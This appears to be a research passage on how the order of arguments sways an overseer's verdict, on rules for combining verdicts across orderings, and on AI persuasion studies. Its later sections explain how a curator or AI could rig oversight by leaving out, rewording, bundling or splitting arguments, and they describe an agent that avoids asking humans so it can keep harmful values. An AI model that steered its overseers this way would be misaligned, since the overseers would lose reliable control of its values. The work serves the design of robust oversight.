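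A model can also have a low average error while missing what is distinctive about a person, by always predicting something close to the population average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models did this when they predicted personality from people's writing. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only within limits. For the night buses, such a twin would give the typical view of people like the overseer. The AI would then be following a group's approval again, though it would look like one person's.

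It also isn't clear how accurate a twin needs to be. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a good score on held-out answers does not show how much new human data researchers can do without. A twin of Hugh would be harder to test, because the held-out answers would have to be verdicts he had given after hours of thought, and he will never give one for most orderings.

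### Whether models reproduce human order effects

Predicting the average is easier than predicting every verdict, because errors on different orderings might cancel. But a designer who wants to rely on the individual predictions needs a model that responds to order as the overseer would. The evidence so far on whether models do this is mostly discouraging, though much of it comes from small models.

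In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 18 pairs of questions in both orders. Its answer to the first question stayed in the conversation when it answered the second. Reversing the order of the pair about Clinton and Gore from a 1997 Gallup poll shifted the model's probabilities of answering yes by 28 and 46 points, compared with 7 and 8 points among the people Gallup interviewed. The QQ equality, which fits many human surveys closely, failed for 13 of the 18 pairs.

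Kang warns against reading much into those failures, because the model was nearly certain of its answers on 17 of the pairs. A model that puts almost all of its probability on one answer doesn't represent the divided opinions of a population. The results also depended on details that should not matter. Swapping the answers' labels, A and B, reversed the verdict on the equality for four of the 13 pairs on which Kang tried it. On one pair from 1979, order had almost no effect when the model answered directly, but when it answered as a survey respondent from that year, the shifts on the two questions added up to about 100 points.

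In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether simulated and real respondents first answered about housing near them or far away. The order changed the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 for four models. Among real people, the change was about 0.04 and could easily have been chance. The researchers did not compare the models with the people directly, so they don't claim that the models were more sensitive to order.

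The order of the answer options can matter as well as the order of the questions. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options changed simulated groups' average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the effect in human surveys is generally modest. That shift is four times the margin in the night bus decision. The researchers suggest that their model's small size may be partly responsible, and they reversed the options in half of their samples to reduce the bias.

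Some other models have been steadier. *CAPE* (2025) gave personality questionnaires to several older models with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, or in rotation. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo produced stable profiles, as people do on such questionnaires, while the profiles from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that the influence of a model's earlier answers on its later ones can differ between models, between releases after further training, and between system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). If Arthur's predictions came from such a model, a routine software update could change the verdict on the night buses even if Hugh and the arguments stayed the same.

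### Order effects in AI judges

Developers also use language models as judges, to compare two answers or grade a piece of work. These models do what an overseer does when weighing a case for and against an action, though they are not meant to imitate anyone in particular. In the closest comparison, a study of legal disputes titled *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model configurations on 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed. Each model read the facts and one argument for each party, then named a winner. Four models of differing skill wrote the arguments, and the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The researchers put each pair of arguments in random order so that position could not consistently favour either advocate, and they ran further trials to measure how much position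 affected the verdict.

When models compare ordinary answers, the size of the order effect varies widely between models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted how often the two judgments were inconsistent. The rate was 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 76% for Llama 3 8B. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran a similar test on summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall bias toward either position. Claude Haiku 4.5 was strongly biased toward the second, and in 794 of the 908 cases where its judgment depended on order, it chose whichever summary came second.

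Some models favour what comes first. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found this primacy effect in Google's Gemma 4 across ten test conditions, but its strength varied at least fivefold between them, so a fixed correction would not work here either. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), researchers placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and left the rest unchanged. The probabilities the models reported depended on its position.

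Judges can also be sensitive to the order of their instructions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied models that grade with a rubric and found biases from the order of the possible scores and the order of the criteria. A designer who shuffles the considerations about the buses but always lists the rating scale from 0 to 1 may leave the bias from score order in place.

### What swapping the order achieves

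The standard remedy is a small-scale version of order-averaging, in which the developer asks the judge twice, with the options swapped the second time, and combines the answers. This is much easier with a model than with a person, because the second conversation need not contain anything from the first. For more than two items, the developer can average over several orderings.

Swapping removes a preference for one position, but it can't produce a judgment that the model never made. If a judge always chooses the second option, each option wins once. The tie is fair to both, but the developer learns nothing about which is better. Suttle and Lillis similarly point out that a judge that seems hard to persuade may be relying on its own analysis, or may be unable to evaluate the arguments and be deciding by their position instead.

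The gains in accuracy have sometimes been small. *LCES* (2025) used models to compare student essays and measured how well the resulting grades agreed with human grades (1 is perfect agreement). Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 51% of the comparisons in one set of essays when the order was reversed. Correcting for this raised agreement from 0.510 to 0.536. For GPT-4o, which was less sensitive to order, the correction raised agreement on another set from 0.649 to 0.653. For GPT-4o-mini, it made agreement slightly worse on both sets. Most of the disagreement with human graders evidently had causes other than order.

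*DIAL* (2026) therefore treats the two problems separately. It first estimates and removes the effect of position, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the judges' results closer to human preferences. A stand-in for Hugh would need both steps, because averaging its predictions over orderings might remove its preference for the first argument, but not a tendency to value clinics more than Hugh does.

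The stand-in's order effects may also differ from the overseer's. Suppose the overseer would give 0.7 with the clinic first and 0.4 with the night workers first, while the model predicts 0.45 and 0.65. The model has the direction of the effect wrong, but its average matches the overseer's, at 0.55. If it predicts 0.40 and 0.56 instead, the average is 0.48 and the AI keeps the buses. The designer couldn't learn from the model's predictions in either case how strongly the overseer's own verdict depends on order.

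Designers could check for this by comparing predictions with first-time verdicts from the overseer. Suppose Hugh hears the arguments about each of 200 proposals once, and a coin flip decides whether he starts with an argument in favour or one against. If the model correctly predicts how order affects him, its errors should average about the same in both groups. With a typical error of 0.2 per prediction, a gap of more than about 0.06 between the groups would be unlikely by chance. This test can reveal a general mistake about how much Hugh favours earlier or later arguments, but it can't show that the model is right about the night buses, because he will hear those arguments for the first time in only one order.

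## Combining the verdicts into one

The order-averaged verdict is a mean, but a designer who has a verdict for each ordering, whether from the overseer or a model, could combine them in other ways, such as taking the median or a majority vote. With only two orderings, the choice of rule makes little difference. In the original night bus example, the mean and median are both 0.55 and a majority vote is a tie. With three considerations, different rules can lead to different decisions.

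### Mean, median, majority and unanimity

Suppose the overseer hears about the clinic, the night workers and the drivers who would lose their jobs. These three considerations can be ordered in six ways. The overseer rates the cut at 0.9 after the two orderings that start with the clinic and at 0.4 after the other four. They rate leaving the buses alone at 0.5 after every ordering.

| Rule | Result | What the AI does |
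|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | Cuts the buses |
| Median | 0.40 | Keeps the buses |
| Majority | Two orderings for the cut, four against | Keeps the buses |
| Unanimity | No agreement either way | Whatever the designer chose as the default |

The mean favours the cut because it reflects how far each rating is from 0.5. Two ratings are 0.4 above 0.5, and four are only 0.1 below. The median and the majority depend on how many ratings fall on each side, so neither would change if the two high ratings were 0.51.

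This makes the median safer if the overseer gets carried away when the clinic comes first. But the median can also hide a serious objection. Suppose four orderings lead to a rating of 0.6 for another proposal and two lead to 0, because the overseer notices only in those two that the proposal would delay ambulances. The mean is 0.4 and the median is 0.6, so an AI that uses the median would go ahead. Christiano's bridge example showed that Hugh's ratings have to reflect the stakes, and the median discards much of that information.

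### What a mean assumes

Taking the mean assumes that the step from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth as much as the step from 0.8 to 0.9. If the ratings only rank the options, the designer could just as well replace 0.9 with 0.65. The overseer would still prefer the cut after the same two orderings, but the mean would fall to 0.48 and the AI would keep the buses. The median and the majority would not change.

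Christiano's framework already relies on a numerical scale, because Arthur treats a guaranteed 0.5 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 1. Averaging over orderings adds the assumption that a value such as 0.7 means the same thing in every run.

That assumption could easily fail. An overseer who begins with a moving account of the clinic might rate everything more generously for the rest of the session. Suppose they rate leaving the buses alone at 0.7 after the two clinic-first orderings and at 0.5 after the other four. That option's average is then 0.57, the same as the cut's, so the cut's apparent lead disappears. The designer should therefore average every option's ratings over the same orderings, instead of comparing one option's average with a fixed number.

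This corrects for a general rise in the ratings, but not for an overseer who uses more of the scale in some runs than in others, which would give those runs more influence on the result. Having the overseer rate a few unrelated actions in every run, such as repainting the bus shelters, can reveal this. If those ratings vary with the order of the arguments about the clinic, the overseer is probably using the scale differently from run to run.

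### A compromise that no ordering ranks first

Taking the mean can also lead to an action the overseer would never choose. Suppose action X cuts all the night buses to fund a full-time clinic, Y keeps all the buses, and Z keeps half of them and opens the clinic three days a week.

| Action | Rating after the first ordering | After the second | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
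| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Z wins even though the overseer prefers X after one ordering and Y after the other. This can be sensible. A town that doesn't know which bank of its river will flood may build a low barrier on both, even though it would build one high barrier if it knew. Choosing Z is a similar hedge if the two orderings are equally good attempts at the same judgment and the overseer would be fairly content with Z after either ordering.

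The case for Z is much weaker if one ordering confuses the overseer. Suppose the second ordering puts a rebuttal before its claim, and the overseer doesn't understand the rebuttal. They then choose X when they understand the arguments, and choosing Z instead gives up 0.4 because of a misunderstanding.

Z may also win only because of how the overseer uses the scale. Some people give 1 to the best option and 0 to the worst, however much is at stake. Suppose the overseer believes after the first ordering that X would save many lives, and after the second that Y would be slightly more convenient. If the ratings reflected how much is at stake, those after the second ordering might be 0 for X, 0.1 for Y and 0.06 for Z. The means would then be 0.5, 0.05 and 0.33, and X would win.

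### Majority verdicts that contradict one another

Majority voting doesn't need a numerical scale, and there is a strong case for it when one question has two possible answers. List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that it is the only rule that meets a few attractive conditions, such as accepting any combination of votes and giving every vote equal weight.

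But a decision often depends on several linked judgments, especially if Hugh judges small steps inside a computation, as Christiano suggests. Let P be the claim that the clinic would treat many people who now go without care, and Q the claim that night workers would have another way home. Hugh approves of the cut only if both are true.

| What comes first | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Accept | Accept | Accept |
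| The night workers | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The drivers | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

The overseer's judgments are consistent after every ordering, but the majority judgments across orderings contradict one another. An AI would keep the buses if it followed the majority verdict on "P and Q", but would cut them if it took the majority verdicts on P and on Q and drew the conclusion itself.

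List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in a companion paper. In one example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though each premise has a two-to-one majority. If an AI combined an overseer's judgments premise by premise, it could similarly take an action that the overseer rejects after every ordering.

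List and Pettit prove that no rule can avoid the problem in every case if it accepts any combination of rational individual judgments, counts everyone equally and treats every proposition in the same way. Avoiding the problem here means producing group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. The theorem is about people, but it depends only on the pattern of judgments, so it also applies to one person's judgments after different orderings of the arguments.

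A designer therefore has to give something up. They could let one ordering decide everything, but whoever picked that ordering would control the verdict. They could settle the premises by majority and derive the rest from them, but someone would have to choose which propositions count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

Another option is to accept a proposition only if a large enough majority supports it. With k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Here k is 3, so the majority must be more than two-thirds. Every majority in the table is exactly two-thirds, so the AI would reach no judgment. Requiring unanimity has the same drawback. List and Pettit expect that most groups that needed such broad agreement could get nothing done.

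Majority voting gives consistent results for any odd number of orderings if the designer can arrange them in a line so that, for every proposition, the orderings that lead to acceptance are all at one end. The majority judgments then match those from the middle ordering. Such an arrangement might be possible if the order of the arguments only made the overseer more or less sympathetic to the clinic.

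### Averaging probabilities instead

List and Pettit's theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, not degrees of confidence. If the overseer instead reports probabilities, and they are coherent after each ordering, their averages are coherent too, so the designer can average them without creating a contradiction. For example, if each "accept" in the table is treated as a probability of 1 and each "reject" as 0, the averages are 2/3 for P, 2/3 for Q and 1/3 for "P and Q". These are coherent because there could be a one-third chance that both P and Q are true, a one-third chance that only P is and a one-third chance that only Q is.

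The contradiction returns if the AI converts each average into a yes or no at 0.5, so it should keep the probabilities until it makes the final decision. It also has to average the probability of "P and Q" directly. Suppose the overseer treats P and Q as independent, giving both a probability of 0.9 after one ordering and 0.1 after the other. The probability that both are true is then 0.81 after the first ordering and 0.01 after the second, for an average of 0.41. If the AI instead averaged P and Q separately and multiplied the results, it would get 0.25.

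### Valid reasoning in different orders

An overseer who makes only valid inferences can also reach opposite conclusions when the order changes. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, List (2002) imagines someone who considers propositions one at a time and starts with an inclination to accept or reject each. They follow that inclination unless the propositions they have already accepted imply the new one or its negation, in which case they accept whichever is implied.

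In List's example, the person is inclined to accept all five of these propositions:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces youth crime.
- If it reduces youth crime, it is justifiable.
- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

Someone who starts with the two propositions about freedom concludes that national service is not justifiable, while someone who starts with the two about crime concludes that it is. In *Framing as Path Dependence*, Gold and List (2004) use the same model to explain framing effects, in which a person's choice depends on how the problem is presented.

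If we apply List's rule to all 120 orderings of the five propositions, the person concludes that national service is justifiable in 92 and not justifiable in 28, so the average support is 77%. The imbalance arises because the person starts with both an argument and a direct inclination in favour, but only an argument against.

Majority voting does worse, because it accepts all five propositions, which cannot all be true. The person accepts each proposition about freedom in 74 of the 120 orderings and each proposition about crime in 106, so every proposition has a majority. List's procedure gives a consistent result for any single ordering, but taking majorities across the orderings brings back the inconsistency the person started with.

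List proves that different orders can lead a person to contradictory conclusions about a proposition if and only if their initial inclinations imply both the proposition and its negation. If an overseer has such inclinations, a designer could point out the conflict and ask them to resolve it, whereas averaging their verdicts leaves it in place.

This remedy may not work for a group. In another of List's examples, a three-member government votes separately on whether to increase spending on education, health and defence, and on whether to raise taxes. Every member opposes higher taxes and has consistent views, but each spending increase has a two-thirds majority. If the government votes on taxes first, it has to refuse one of the spending increases. If it votes on spending first, it has to raise taxes against the wishes of every member. A parliament of simulated overseers, like the one in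 *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, could face the same problem if it voted on linked questions one at a time.

### Keeping only what holds under every presentation

Economists face a similar difficulty when they evaluate policies for people whose choices depend on presentation. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use the term "ancillary condition" for a feature of a choice that may affect what someone chooses but that an evaluator treats as irrelevant to which option is better. The way someone presents the options is one example. Bernheim and Rangel propose that x is better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. In symbols, where C(S, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose from the menu S under condition d:

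**x P\* y if and only if y is not in C(S, d), for every S that contains both x and y and every d**

If the overseer always chooses the option they rate highest, x is better than y exactly when they rate x higher after every ordering of the arguments. Bernheim and Rangel compare this to treating the person under each condition as a separate self and requiring all the selves to agree.

The rule doesn't rank X, Y and Z, because each has a higher rating than each of the others after at least one ordering. Suppose a fourth option, W, has a rating of 0.3 after both orderings. Z is then better than W, so the AI should not choose W when Z is available. Z remains acceptable, although the overseer would never choose it when all four options are available. Bernheim and Rangel defend a similar result with the example of someone who prefers strawberry jam to any other single flavour but takes nothing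 when there are thirty flavours. Strawberry might still be the best option for that person.

The rule requires no numerical scale and no theory of why order affects the overseer. The designer only has to know what the overseer would choose, and to decide which choices count and which of their features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle, whereas majority voting can, because one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z and a third Z to X. They also prove that their rule never ranks an option as inferior if the person would choose it from the same menu under some condition that counts, and that no other rule with this property makes finer distinctions.

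The rule may, however, decide very little. Adding an ordering can remove a comparison but never create one, and with ten considerations, a single dissenting verdict among the 3,628,800 possible orderings is enough to remove it. A designer also can't confirm unanimity from a sample. If the overseer preferred the cut after all 738 of a random sample of orderings, the designer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.4% of all orderings (nearly 15,000) would lead to the opposite preference.

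Bernheim and Rangel would reduce conflicts by excluding choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This choice doesn't show that the visitors want to be hit. A designer could similarly exclude any ordering after which the overseer can't explain what a rebuttal was answering. The designer would need evidence about the overseer's understanding, because excluding an ordering for producing the wrong verdict would assume that the right verdict is already known.

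They are more sceptical about following whichever choice a person makes most often, for two reasons. First, an evaluator can multiply the variations of a condition, so it is unclear how to count them. This is less of a problem for orderings, because they form a definite list and the designer assigns their weights in advance. Second, people may choose best in a rare condition. This objection applies to both the majority and the mean, since the overseer might properly understand a complicated proposal in only a few orderings.

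### Learning from consistent choosers

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) object that one can learn nothing from unanimity about people whose choices depend on presentation. Unanimity is also hard to apply, because researchers usually see each person choose only once. They propose a way to learn from the people whose choices don't depend on presentation, without knowing who they are.

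The method assumes that what people prefer doesn't depend on the presentation, and that which presentation a person sees is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign it at random. It also assumes that people who would choose the same option under both presentations really prefer it, and that the presentation shifts people's choices in only one direction.

In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Given the assumptions, 40% would agree under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Among the consistent customers, the share who prefer to agree is therefore 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.35), or 53%. Let L be the share who choose an option under the presentation that makes it less popular, and H the share under the one that makes it more popular. The formula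 is:

**share of consistent choosers who prefer the option = L ÷ (L + 1 − H)**

For the question about Communist journalists, L is 36% and H is 73%, which gives 57%. The average over the two orders was 54.5%, which is closer to one half because it counts everyone who follows the order as half a yes. Goldin and Reck note that this difference could change the result of a referendum that requires a supermajority. If 51% of voters favour a proposal under either wording, 24% oppose it under either and 25% follow the wording, average support is 63.5%, which is short of a two-thirds majority, but support among consistent voters is 68%.

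The formula doesn't measure what everyone else prefers. Under all four assumptions, the share of all customers who prefer to share their data could be from 40% to 65%. If the presentation can affect people in opposite directions, the range widens to between 5% and 100%. The method also fails if a bias affects people in the same way under every presentation, because a consistent error then looks like a preference.

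People who choose consistently may also have different preferences from those who don't. Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default in a pension plan were more likely to prefer enrolment. They suggest adjusting for characteristics such as education, or varying something that affects people's sensitivity to presentation but not their preferences, such as by asking some of them to memorize a ten-digit number first.

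If Hugh rates the night bus proposal at 0.7 with the arguments in one order and 0.4 in the other, he is not a consistent chooser on that question. A designer could adapt the method to use Hugh's own decisions instead of those of people who are consistent. Hugh would judge many similar proposals once each, with the arguments in a random order, and the formula would estimate how often he approves of the proposals on which order makes no difference. The estimate might still be of little use for the night bus proposal. Order is most likely to matter when the arguments are closely balanced, so the proposals on which Hugh is consistent would mostly be easy ones.

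### Reporting the spread, and deferring

Since none of these rules is safe in every case, an AI should report more than one number. For the six orderings, it could report a mean of 0.57, a range from 0.4 to 0.9 and a majority of four to two against the cut. Readers would then see that the decision depends on the rule.

A predictor that has learned only Hugh's average rating can't provide these figures. The designers have to include the order of the arguments in its training data so that it can predict a rating for each ordering. The range from the lowest to the highest rating tends to widen as the sample grows, so the range of the middle 90% of ratings is easier to compare between decisions.

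The AI could defer when the spread is wide, leaving the decision to the real overseer, but the width of the spread is a poor guide by itself. If the alternative to an action is rated 0.5, ratings for the action from 0.6 to 0.95 all favour it, even though they are far apart. The choice hardly matters if the ratings are 0.49 and 0.52, even though they fall on opposite sides of 0.5.

A better guide is how far each action could fall short of the best alternative under some ordering, which decision theorists call regret. In the example with six orderings, cutting the buses falls short by at most 0.1, and keeping them by as much as 0.4. If the designer allows a shortfall of up to 0.2, the AI can make the cut. For the overseer who gives 0.9 in one order and 0.2 in the other, cutting the buses could fall short by 0.3 and keeping them by 0.4, so the AI should defer. Like the mean, this test assumes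 the ratings share a common scale.

Deferring has the same effect as deciding against the cut if the clinic's funding expires before the overseer answers, because the buses keep running in the meantime. The designer can account for this by having Hugh rate the delay as another action. Hugh could also rate a smaller trial, such as cutting one route for three months.

When the AI does defer, it can tell the overseer that their verdict depends on order and ask them to decide. Their answer may depend on whether they regard the order effect as an error or as part of what they value, and on which verdict the AI describes first. Bernheim and Rangel argue more generally that a choice between one's own conflicting choices is just another choice, with ancillary conditions of its own. Asking the overseer to settle the conflict can therefore lead to another question of the same kind, with no natural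 place to stop. A designer can limit the problem by randomizing which verdict the AI describes first and deciding in advance to treat the overseer's answer as final.

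## What influence a curator keeps after averaging

Somebody has to supply the arguments, however a designer combines the verdicts. A curator who can no longer choose the order of the arguments may still choose which ones to include, how to word them, and where one ends and the next begins.

### What averaging removes

If the curator can't affect the set of considerations, the weights on the orderings, or the conditions in which the overseer hears each ordering, then nothing in the weighted sum of verdicts, Σ q(p) × V(p), depends on the curator. The average is therefore the same whichever order the curator prefers. This is true of any overseer, whether they show primacy, recency or something more erratic, because the reasoning doesn't rely on particular values of V(p).

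V(p) depends on how the overseer hears each ordering, including the wording of each item, the intervals between items, and the overseer's state of mind at the start. A curator who chats with the overseer about the clinic the evening before can change every V(p) without changing the order.

If the designer uses a random sample of orderings, the result varies by chance. The curator still can't push it in a chosen direction, as long as someone else draws the orderings after the curator submits the list.

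### Unriggable and uninfluenceable processes

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives precise names to two kinds of protection against this sort of influence. The paper studies an agent that learns what to aim for while it acts. A reward function is a rule that scores everything that might happen, and a learning process gives each reward function R a probability after each complete history h of actions and observations. The danger is that the agent will act so as to "learn" whichever reward function is easiest to satisfy.

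A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment μ (the way the world responds to the agent) settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent can only gather evidence about which environment it is in:

**P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ**

A process is unriggable if the agent can't change what it expects to learn on average. Let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy π (a policy is a plan for choosing actions), from any point in the history onwards:

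**Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h), summed over all complete histories h**

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier, so it earns 10 points under the banker reward function, while medicine earns 1 under the doctor reward function. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals an answer that already existed. If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

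If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the process is riggable, and the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father earns 1, even though asking her is worse under both reward functions.

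Suppose the overseer's verdict on the night buses is 0.7 when the clinic argument comes first and 0.4 when the workers argument does. A curator who chooses the ordering is in the same position as the child who knows what each parent will say. If one ordering is drawn at random instead, the expected verdict is 0.55 whatever the curator does, so the process is unriggable. The average over all orderings of a fixed list is uninfluenceable, since it depends only on the overseer, the list and the weights.

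Unriggability alone can leave a loophole. In a chess example from the same paper, a coin decides which colour an agent plays and whether its goal is for white or black to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goals but not the colours. Each goal still has a probability of one half, but the agent now has to lose its own game, which is much easier than winning. Similarly, suppose one coin decides both which district would lose its buses, east or west, and which argument the overseer hears first. A curator who wants the cut only in the east can arrange for the overseer to hear about the clinic first if the coin picks the east, and about the night workers first if it picks the west. Each ordering is as likely as before, but the AI makes the cut only if the coin picks the east.

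Averaging the verdict over both orderings removes this loophole, and so does deciding the order with a separate coin flip. But if the curator chooses the list, the expected verdict depends on the curator again, and the process is riggable.

### What a curator can do with the list

The belief-adjustment model from the experiments on order effects shows how much the list can matter. The starting rating and the threshold for the cut are again 0.5, and every argument has a strength of 0.6 unless the table gives another figure.

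| What the curator submits | Average |
|---|---|
| One argument for the cut (the clinic) and one against (the night workers) | 0.50 |
| The clinic only | 0.80 |
| A second favourable argument, as strong as the first | 0.66 |
| The clinic argument twice in different words, with half the strength the second time | 0.55 |
| The clinic argument in two parts, with the same total force | 0.51 |
| A more forceful version of the clinic argument, with a strength of 0.7 | 0.55 |
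| Both arguments in a single item, with the clinic last | 0.68 |

Omission has the largest effect. A curator could get a verdict of at most 0.68 from this overseer by choosing the order of the two arguments, but leaving out the night workers gives 0.80. Averaging doesn't correct for the omission, because the night workers are missing from every ordering.

An AI may have a motive to leave things out even while it is supposedly learning what people want. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that gives equal credence to the view that it should bake cakes and the view that it should cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks, people will tell it that baking cakes is right. If it asks, it will value only cakes and bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, each death counts for a half, so three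 deaths are worth 1.5, and the agent therefore avoids asking. Armstrong's remedy is a rule that no action may change the agent's expected probability that any given values are correct. This rule, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", is an early form of unriggability.

Wording is harder to measure than omission. Armstrong lists several ways an agent could steer the answers it gets, including asking leading questions, using deliberately ambiguous terms, and choosing times when people are especially tired or alert. People also tend to judge the two main trolley cases differently, so an agent that generalizes from examples could ask about whichever gives the answer it wants.

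Bundling is the reverse of splitting. Suppose there are two arguments for the cut and two against, each of strength 0.6, so the average is 0.50. If the curator combines the two opposing arguments into one item that keeps their full force, the average rises to 0.55, because there is now one opposing item, instead of two, that could come last.

A curator can also fix the order of points within an item. A curator might write, "Although people who work nights would lose their way home, the clinic would treat people who now go without care." The designer can shuffle whole items, but the overseer always hears these two points in that sequence. If this is the only item, there is only one ordering and the average is 0.68, the same as if the curator had chosen the order. Cross-references between items have a similar effect. If the clinic item begins "These journeys matter less than...", it is hard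 to follow unless the item about night workers comes first.

A curator can do the same thing with a false precedence constraint, by calling the clinic argument a rebuttal and insisting that it follow the argument about the night workers. Unlike a real rebuttal, the clinic argument makes sense by itself. A designer can check this by showing only that argument to people new to the subject and asking them to explain it.

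### From control of order to control of number

In the belief-adjustment model, adding an argument matters much more than splitting one. A second favourable argument raises the average from 0.50 to 0.66, and a third raises it to 0.74, which is more than the curator could get by choosing the order of the original two. Adding arguments isn't always manipulation, because the overseer ought to take new arguments into account if they are sound and distinct. The problem arises when a curator searches hard for arguments on one side and stops after finding one on the other.

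Splitting the clinic argument in two gives parts that each close about 37% of the remaining gap and together close 60%. The average rises only because the argument about the night workers now comes last in a third of the orderings instead of half. The average stays below 0.53 however many parts the curator creates. Even 0.51 is enough for the cut if the original average is exactly on the threshold, but splitting would rarely change the outcome otherwise.

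Splitting works far better on an overseer who shows extreme primacy. Suppose the first item the overseer hears settles the verdict, at 0.7 if the item is favourable and 0.3 if it isn't. With one item on each side, the average is 0.50. If the curator splits the favourable case into n items, a favourable item comes first in n out of every n + 1 orderings, and the average is:

**(0.7 × n + 0.3) ÷ (n + 1)**

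The average is 0.57 for two items, 0.62 for four and 0.66 for nine. As the number grows, it approaches 0.7, which is what the curator would get by choosing the order. A curator who can't choose the order can therefore still raise the average by increasing the number of items, without adding any information. The other side can bring the average back to 0.50 by splitting its own case into nine items, but the overseer then has to hear 18 items.

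### What changes minds in persuasion experiments

How much the number of arguments matters for real people is partly an empirical question, and recent experiments with persuasive AI bear on it. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk with language models about political issues. In the persuasive conversations, each model argued for a set position using one of eight strategies. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

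Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point with every method tested. A curator may therefore gain more from finding another dozen claims than from working out which ones suit a particular overseer. However, a detailed model of that overseer might allow better tailoring than these experiments did.

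If each extra claim adds 0.3 points, 17 of them would add about 0.05 to a rating on Hugh's scale, which equals the whole margin in the original night bus decision. However, the people in these experiments heard only one side, whereas an overseer normally hears both.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled persuaders, including elite competitive debaters. Even after coaching, the debaters moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters in the first round wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

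Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the limit on the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, so it doesn't isolate the effect of making more claims. The reported figures also imply that the coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation. The limited AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

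Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade people, and these have different implications for a curator:

- Each claim may add a little to the case, as in the belief-adjustment model. Padding a list with new arguments then works well, but splitting an old one doesn't.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Variety then helps the curator, and splitting is again of little use.
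- People may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Splitting could then work almost as well as finding new arguments.

The data do not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could tell them apart by presenting the same material as two items or as nine, and comparing both with nine distinct arguments.

Wording seems to matter less consistently. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) attributes part of one model's advantage to words that express conviction, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". But in the contest with debaters and other human persuaders, the AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead.

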